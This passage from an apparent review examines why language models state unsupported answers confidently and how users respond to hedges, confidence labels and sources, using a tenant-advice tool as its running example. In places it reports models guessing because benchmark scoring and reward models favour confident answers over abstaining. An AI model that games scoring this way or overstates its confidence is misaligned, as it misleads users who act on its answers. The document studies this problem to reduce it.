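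The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. OpenAI stresses that a model can abstain, and that abstaining may even be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Why guessing wins on benchmarks

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess, and they partly do. But they also compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, then

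$$\text{expected score for answering} = p, \qquad \text{expected score for abstaining} = 0.$$

Answering is better than abstaining for any $p$ above zero, even for a birthday guess with $p = 1/365$. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the beliefs about the right answer.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

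The same scoring can discourage developers from adopting a fix. In February 2026 the researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The net score in the table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
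| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score, so a developer who reports only accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two popular leaderboards, and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. It gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so a model may score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports each model's calibration error, but its main score is accuracy.

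The survey, from mid-2025, shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much of models' guessing results from it. Measuring that would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules. Still, the argument is plausible because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods as well as to advertise. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize errors and to state the penalty in each question.

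### What post-training does to calibration

Training also uses right-or-wrong scoring directly when a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names such rewards as one cause of poor calibration.

In the tenants' tool, for example, suppose that on questions like the tenant's, "60" is right 58% of the time and "90" is right 38% of the time. A model that gives the two answers with those probabilities will be right in about $0.58^2 + 0.38^2 = 48\%$ of cases, while one that always answers "60" will be right in 58%. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the token probability of "60" towards 1. This makes the model more accurate but also much more overconfident, because the chance that "60" is right stays at 0.58.

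OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made this kind of calibration loss widely known in 2023. The model's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after post-training. The comparison did not show whether the cause was post-training itself or the chat format that comes with it, which divides text into a user's messages and an assistant's replies.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effects of post-training and the chat format separately in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave multiple-choice questions to three versions of six open models: the base model, the post-trained model without the chat format, and the post-trained model with it. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 72% and then 73%. The expected calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19 and then 0.22, so post-training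 caused most of the increase and the chat format added a little. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Asking the models for a percentage did not avoid the problem. The average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. The test was severe because the researchers asked for a confidence level in each of the four options, three of which were always wrong, so a model that rated every option as likely would do very badly.

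Human preferences may add to the overconfidence through the reward model, a second model that learns to predict those preferences and scores the LLM's responses during post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jixuan Leng and others, which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. An LLM trained on those scores will learn to sound sure.

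The bias may well come from the people who compare the answers. A rater who can't check a claim about notice periods has to judge it mostly by how it reads, and "must give you 60 days" reads better than "probably 60 days, but I could not confirm this". But a biased reward model is only indirect evidence that raters are biased, because if firm answers are more often correct in the comparisons, the model could learn to favour firmness even from raters who cared only about accuracy.

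OpenAI notes that post-training has reduced some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. So a post-trained model can make fewer false statements than its base model and still be worse at indicating which ones are false.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

A further bias affects tools that ask a model to rate its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's reply, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options of each question in both positions, so the two versions contained the same answers.

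The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 18 percentage points when the researchers asked for a percentage and 27 points when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. It was 16 points when they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model they tested, the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points, respectively.

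Some extra confidence in an answer the model chose would be reasonable, because a chosen answer is more likely to be right than an arbitrary one. That does not justify the gap here, because the researchers presented every option in turn as the model's own answer, including those it would never have picked. Flattery doesn't explain the gap either, since it would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

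The wording may account for part of the effect. In the percentage version, the prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so both the wording and the position of the text changed. The size of the bias also varies by model, and for Llama 3.1 70B the gap in percentages was only 1.5 points.

Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

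### Signals for known and unknown

The causes described so far explain why a model may state something as fact when it lacks the information, but not whether anything inside the model indicates that the information is missing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment that found an internal signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku for whether the model recognizes a name. A group of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active by default. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this default, and the model answers. When the name is unknown, as with "Michael Batkin", the default stays active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

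The mechanism can also fail without researchers interfering, when the model has learned a name but not the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A tenancy tool could fail in the same way, since the name of a well-known housing act appears much more often in training text than the notice period in one of its sections. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

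A model's internal signal for whether it recognizes a name seems to arise in pretraining. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts, and found directions in that activity that distinguish familiar athletes and films from unfamiliar ones. Pushing the activity along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so chat training probably connected an existing signal to refusal.

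Models often answer even if they have an internal signal of uncertainty. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the moment before the first word of the reply, when a model has a score for every possible token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

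Researchers tested ten models on answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the information asked for, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

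Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that control whether it answers or abstains. They fitted an adjustable gate to every part and saw which gates resisted being opened or closed. Typically about 5% of the parts mattered. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. Amplifying the first group tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the second group a thousandfold still left the models answering many unanswerable questions. The researchers conclude that the tendency to answer builds up early and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

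This fits the 27%, but the models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so in this test they did not answer too readily overall. They are better described as using their information poorly. A small classifier using the activity of the parts involved made the right decision 81% of the time, against 69% for the models, and cut mistaken abstentions from 32% to 13%. The study covers only questions that lack an answer, so it doesn't explain why a model gets an answerable question wrong.

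### Incentives or architecture?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) respond to a September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues and reject the idea that better scoring can cure hallucination. The two sides agree that pretraining produces falsehoods but disagree about whether a model can learn when to abstain.

Ackermann and Emanuilov start from the fact that a language model learns relations between words and has no access to what the words refer to. A low token probability means only that the continuation was rare in similar text, which can happen because the fact is missing or because the phrasing is unusual. The model produces "I don't know" like any other string of tokens, when the context resembles those in which such strings appeared in training. Rewarding that answer will make it more common in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the model will fill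 the gap with something plausible. On this view, no reward can give the model a way to check its answers against the world, so the check has to come from outside the model.

They support this with their own system, the Licensing Oracle, which compares a model's answer with a structured database and blocks anything the database does not confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, it blocked every false answer. They report that without it, the model kept giving false answers even after prompting or further training gave it the option to abstain.

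The argument is right about truth, but it goes too far in denying that ignorance has any counterpart inside the model. The experiments on familiar names found such a counterpart, and changing it changed whether the model answered. Nguyen and colleagues found that information about whether a question can be answered is present before the first word of the reply. These signals are statistical, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would expect, but abstention needs only a signal that correlates with being wrong. Weather forecasters can likewise be calibrated without access to tomorrow's weather.

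On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly everything, and its overall accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. It had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, without using an outside database to identify them.

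The Licensing Oracle's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that passes only what a reliable database confirms will, almost by design, make no errors on questions the database covers. The result shows that an outside check can be sufficient to reduce hallucinations, but not that one is necessary. Training a model to abstain may also have prevented many errors, even if some remain.

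Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is hardest to answer for falsehoods that are common in the training text. If hundreds of websites still give an outdated notice period, every internal signal favours answering, and changing the penalty for errors would make no difference. The mistake could be found only by checking the current statute.

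## How users read fluent answers, hedges and confidence scores

An overconfident answer harms a tenant only if the tenant acts on it. Human-factors researchers therefore distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). A tenant may distrust chatbots in general and still refuse a rent increase because the tool answered "60 days".

### Overreliance and sensible deference

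Overreliance means acting on a tool's wrong output without checking it, when the risk of error justified a check. In the tool B example, suppose a tenant loses 20 times as much from an uncaught error as from a check. Checking is then worthwhile for answers marked 57% but not for those marked 97%. A tenant who acts on a wrong answer marked 57% without checking it has overrelied. The 21 tenants who get a wrong answer marked 97% and don't check it are unlucky, but they have relied sensibly on a tool that is usually right. The opposite mistake is underreliance, which includes rejecting a correct answer or making a check that the risk did not justify.

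Experimenters rarely know how much effort participants would need to check the advice they are given. Most count how often people follow wrong advice, and this count includes both overreliance and sensible deference.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can spot weak answers from the text alone. Readers who could do this would hardly need a confidence label. The researchers showed people in the United States a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, but didn't show it to participants.

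The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini on trivia. The participants' ratings reached only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the participants' ratings matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models.

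The study's design partly explains the overestimate. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have looked overconfident even if their expectations were reasonable. The design doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because adding 20 points to every rating would leave the AUROC unchanged.

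The gap arose partly because wrong answers came with fluent explanations, just as right ones did. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer after it had chosen one. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readers can mistake fluency for accuracy or expertise.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A second experiment compared long explanations, short explanations and bare answers, with median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5. Confidence was highest with long explanations and lowest with bare answers. The AUROC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. If the tenants' tool added a paragraph on why notice periods exist,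 tenants would probably become surer of the 60 days without any better reason to be.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Reading an answer can also change whether people admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model's answers were almost always wrong.

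In Studies 1a and 1b, participants could choose whether to ask the AI for advice. Studies 2 to 4 added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, with payments | AI, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
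| "I don't know", Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| "I don't know", Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| "I don't know", Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| "I don't know", Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payments, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

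Payments made people somewhat more careful. Paid participants asked the AI for help on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. With AI available, payments raised the share of correct answers in all three studies. But payments restored few of the missing "I don't know" responses, even though under these rules an answer is worth giving only if it is at least as likely to be right as wrong. In Study 2, paid participants with AI got 17% right and about 81% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 38 cents over the six questions, while paid participants without AI lost about 8 cents.

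Marcoccia and colleagues found that payments raised the share of "I don't know" responses by similar, small amounts with and without AI, although they had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect. They conclude that AI makes people less willing, but not less able, to withhold an answer.

Because the AI's advice was deliberately wrong, the drop in "I don't know" responses can't be explained by participants learning the right answer from it. Correct answers also fell, which implies that some participants gave up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one.

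But the participants had no way of knowing that this assistant nearly always failed. If someone's usual chatbot is right about most things, trusting it about the colour of a turtle is reasonable, especially when a mistake costs nothing. The unpaid conditions are therefore weak evidence of overreliance as defined above. The paid conditions are stronger evidence, because errors cost money and declining was free, though 10 cents is a small stake. The experiments can't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, where it is often correct, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested reliable advice. The scoring may also exaggerate the change slightly, because it counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. No condition varied how sure the advice sounded, so the results don't show whether a hedge would have restored some of the lost caution.

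### Following an AI that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short rationale.

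In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over a task but keep judging the result. They count every wrong answer participants followed as surrender. This count overstates the problem, because the chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that people often make on their own. Someone who worked through the puzzle, wrongly reached 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because it compares people with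 and without the wrong advice.

Even this chatbot improved accuracy on average. With right and wrong advice equally common, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than those without. But their average confidence rose more, from 65.3% to 77.0%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26. Shaw and Nave write that such deference is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best choice when the system is statistically superior. But people deferred almost as readily when the answer was wrong.

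In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, against 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%), so they became more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Payments alone had a weak effect on the film questions, which suggests that feedback accounted for much of the improvement, although the tasks were very different.

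### What a hedge changes

A tool's maker can change its wording, though it can't pay tenants to be careful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. If readers adopt an AI's confidence this easily, a well-placed hedge should make them less sure.

Hedges affect how much people trust an answer. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence in the answers rose clearly at each step, for all three models. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate hedges, they then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. In those cases, the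 calibration gap and the discrimination gap were narrower than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a tool whose hedges they had learned were reliable.

Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. A tenant who reads "probably 60 days, but I could not confirm this" also can't improve on the answer unless the tool gives them a way to check it, such as a link to the statute or a lawyer's number.

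*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did find that hedges improved people's answers. In the study, 404 participants received medical questions with answers from an AI system. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and more of their final answers were correct. An exploratory analysis suggests that they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The two experiments are compatible because participants in the medical study only had to agree or disagree with the system, so anyone who rightly rejected its answer was left with the correct one. With four options, rejecting a wrong answer still leaves three to choose from.

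In the medical study, impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects than hedges with "I", and these effects were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge may not be significant either, so the result doesn't prove that "I" matters. It is still a reason for makers to test the exact phrase they plan to use.

Readers may also react to a hedge much more strongly than the tool's maker intends. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it.

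| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The drop to 4% is far too large to be chance. "I'm not sure" was also a very common hedge in the output of the chat models the researchers examined. If the tenants' tool put it before every answer with a 57% chance of being right, nearly all tenants would disregard those answers, although more than half would be correct. That would be safe for tenants who can call a lawyer, but the others would lose the best guess available to them.

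### Labels, percentages and sources

A designer can put a confidence label beside an answer without changing its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such displays on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Below the answer, participants saw a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons combined with confident or doubtful wording. A control group saw only the answer.

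The confidence displays made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, and percentages did not have a reliably larger effect than labels. In the percentage version, "high" meant 85% and "low" meant 30%. A 30% score means the answer is probably wrong, yet people rated low-confidence answers well above the middle of the scale.

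This seems to conflict with the strong effects of hedges that Steyvers and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that their participants judged 40 answers each and could notice that some sounded surer than others, while participants in the screenshot experiment saw a single label and had nothing to compare it with. Steyvers and colleagues also put the hedge in the first words of the answer, where readers were unlikely to miss it. Tenants who ask one question a year are more like the participants who saw one screenshot.

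Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been correct. Participants now trusted right answers far more than wrong ones, and the type of display no longer mattered. This result doesn't count much against confidence labels, because people who know whether an answer is correct don't need an estimate of how likely it was to be correct. Labels are meant to help before people know, and at that stage they had a small but real effect.

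After the reveal, trust fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label. A low-confidence label on a right answer did less damage, so the researchers suggest that makers may want to err on the side of low confidence. But a tool that gives answers a confidence score of 70% when 85% of them are right is also miscalibrated, and its users will make checks they don't need.

### What "85% confident" means to users

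Users disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, and most preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more precise. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought that high confidence meant the system had checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

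Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but any of these readings could mislead a tenant. Suppose the tool marks its answer about the rent increase 85%, meaning 85% of such answers are right. A tenant who thinks 85% of the text is accurate may assume the main point is right and only a detail is wrong. One who thinks the figure measures agreement with a source may trust an outdated leaflet. The tenant who believes the tool has already verified the answer has the least reason to call a lawyer. The association could prevent most of these misreadings by writing out the record: "Lawyers checked 300 answers like this one, and 255 were right."

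People also seem not to think of consulting an AI's confidence. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by the same researchers, about 95% said they checked AI answers at least some of the time, mostly by looking for more information online or reviewing the sources the AI had given. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, although nearly four in five considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice. These habits are self-reported, and people may check less often than they say.

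Users like sources because they can inspect them, but several interviewees admitted that they might skip the links when in a hurry. A link can raise trust even if nobody opens it, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support for the claim.

### More detail is not always better

A single percentage for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested showing confidence for each part and got mixed results. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, separate scores for the steps of the argument, or a heatmap that coloured each word by its token probability. Participants could follow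 links and search the web before answering.

The word-by-word heatmap made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, and they left people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to check less themselves, as if the scores had replaced a search. No display reliably improved accuracy.

The tenants' example helps explain why the heatmap failed. In "Your landlord must give you 60 days' written notice", a heatmap would colour both "60" and "written", though "written" had a lower probability only because the sentence could have been phrased differently. The words around them would look safe, and a mostly uncoloured answer may have reassured people. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept confidence scores typical of current methods, including overconfident ones, so better scores might have helped more. Each display also used its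 own graphics and its own way of estimating uncertainty, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the level of detail alone.

### Why "likely" means different things to different readers

Verbal hedges such as "likely" avoid the false precision of percentages, but readers translate them into different degrees of belief. "Likely" has no fixed boundary in ordinary language. Someone who expects legal advice to be certain may read it as a warning, while someone used to guesses from friends may find it reassuring.

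Even moderate differences in how readers interpret a hedge can change what they do. Suppose the tool writes "likely" when an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and an error is five times as bad for the user as having to check. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 80%. A tenant who takes "likely" to mean 60% will rightly check. One who takes it to mean 85% won't, even though the expected harm from an error is 1.5 times the burden of checking. The tool used the word consistently in both cases, so a hedge can be calibrated only relative to a group of readers, and a maker has to find out how that group understands it.

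*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* measured how readers interpret expressions of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write answers that expressed confidence in many different ways in each language. For 80 of these answers per language, native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. Even a single reader did not read a hedge as a precise number. The average width of a reader's range went from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi.

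The ranges readers gave also differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to phrases meant to express very low confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases meant to express high confidence. A tool that translated its English hedges word for word could sound too sure to an Italian-speaking tenant and too doubtful to a Japanese-speaking one.

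The evidence for specific languages is weak, because only seven to ten people rated the phrases in each. The model also wrote new phrases in every language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. The study probably understates disagreement in one respect, because it excluded raters whose lower bound for a high-certainty phrase was under 40%, or whose upper bound for a low-certainty phrase was over 60%. This removes careless raters, but it would also remove anyone who sincerely read the phrases that way.

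A tool can make hedges less ambiguous by pairing each one with a number and an explanation, for example "likely (about 70% of such answers are right)". The number narrows the range of probabilities that readers might take "likely" to mean, and the explanation rules out the other meanings that people attach to a bare percentage.

### Do users learn to ignore hedges?

A common objection to hedging is that people soon stop paying attention to it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, raises this possibility for the standard disclaimers under many AI answers, which users may come to overlook as they do advertising banners. It also raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. One of the eight interviewees described a low-confidence label this way.

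Ignoring a hedge can be reasonable. Suppose an error costs five times as much as a check. If tool C attaches "I may be wrong" to all 1,000 of its answers, of which 150 are wrong, a check saves on average only $0.15 \times 5 = 0.75$ times what it costs, so tenants should ignore the warning. If tool B attaches the same words only to its 300 doubtful answers, of which 129 are wrong, a check saves 2.15 times what it costs, so tenants should make it. Tenants who ignore tool C's warning aren't overrelying on the tool, but the habit would hurt them if they carried it over to tool B.

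To learn which warnings deserve attention, people need to find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

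Trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues did not test hedges, and five conversations give people little experience with an assistant. But if people can't notice without feedback that an assistant is always wrong, they are unlikely to work out on their own whether it is wrong more often when it says "probably" than when it says "certainly". They could still stop noticing the word through repetition, even without feedback. None of these experiments followed the same people for months to see whether that happens.

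Tenants get little feedback. Someone who relies on a wrong notice period may find out only when a tribunal rules on the rent increase, and someone who wrongly accepts an increase may never find out. Publishing the success rate for each label would give tenants some of this feedback. The association should also watch what tenants do, since Microsoft warns designers that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. For example, the association could show the "doubtful" label to a random half of the tenants who receive doubtful answers and count how many in each half call the volunteer. If the label leads to many extra calls in the first month but hardly any in the sixth, tenants have probably stopped reading it.

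## Estimating confidence and training models to report it

Before the tenants' association can label an answer "doubtful", its software must estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Methods for doing this differ in cost and in how much access to the model they need. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 of them on medical consultations. Eleven use only the model's text output, while the other 16 need its internal numbers, which many commercial providers hide.

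| Method | What the software does | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| True-or-false question | Shows the model its answer and reads the probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Stated percentage | Asks the model for a number | Text only | A few tokens or one short call |
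| Agreement | Collects ten answers and counts how many match | Text only | Nine more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Groups ten answers by meaning and measures the spread | Text only | Nine more answers and up to 45 comparisons |
| Classifier on activations | Predicts correctness from the model's internal activity | Internal activity, plus graded answers for training | Almost none |

### Getting a number from one answer

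Token probabilities take almost no extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway. For a multiple-choice question, the software takes the probabilities of the option letters, rescales them to add up to 1 and uses the largest as the confidence. For free text, it usually averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared several methods on open models. Option-letter probabilities gave the best calibration on multiple-choice questions. On free-text answers, average token probability had an ECE of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for confidence estimated from the models' hedges.

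*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) found that length-adjusted token probability was a poor guide to correctness on open-ended questions, and no better in more capable models. This is partly because a model spreads its probability over different phrasings of the same answer.

A true-or-false question avoids much of this problem because it asks about the claim instead of its wording. The software shows the model the question with the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and computes

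$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this figure with average token probability on science questions. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the ECE fell from 0.134 to 0.080 with one prompt and 0.064 with another. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it fell from 0.383 to only 0.320 and 0.339. If a provider hides token probabilities, the software can ask the question repeatedly and calculate the share of "True" replies. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes this variant.

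Any chatbot can be prompted to give its confidence as a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this by showing the model its full response and requesting a number from 0 to 100. But these percentages were the worst calibrated of all the methods on the multilingual multiple-choice questions. Models tended to report multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

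### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach is to collect several answers to the same question and use the share that agree as the confidence estimate. The software has to pick tokens with some randomness, because a model that always outputs its most probable token will give the same answer every time. Generating ten answers also takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

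Some results make this method look better than it is. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, but calculated it from how many of the ten were correct, which requires an answer key. A tool in use has no answer key, so it can only count how many samples agree.

To count agreement in free text, the software must decide when two sentences mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. A second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if both do, the answers go into one group. With $p_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

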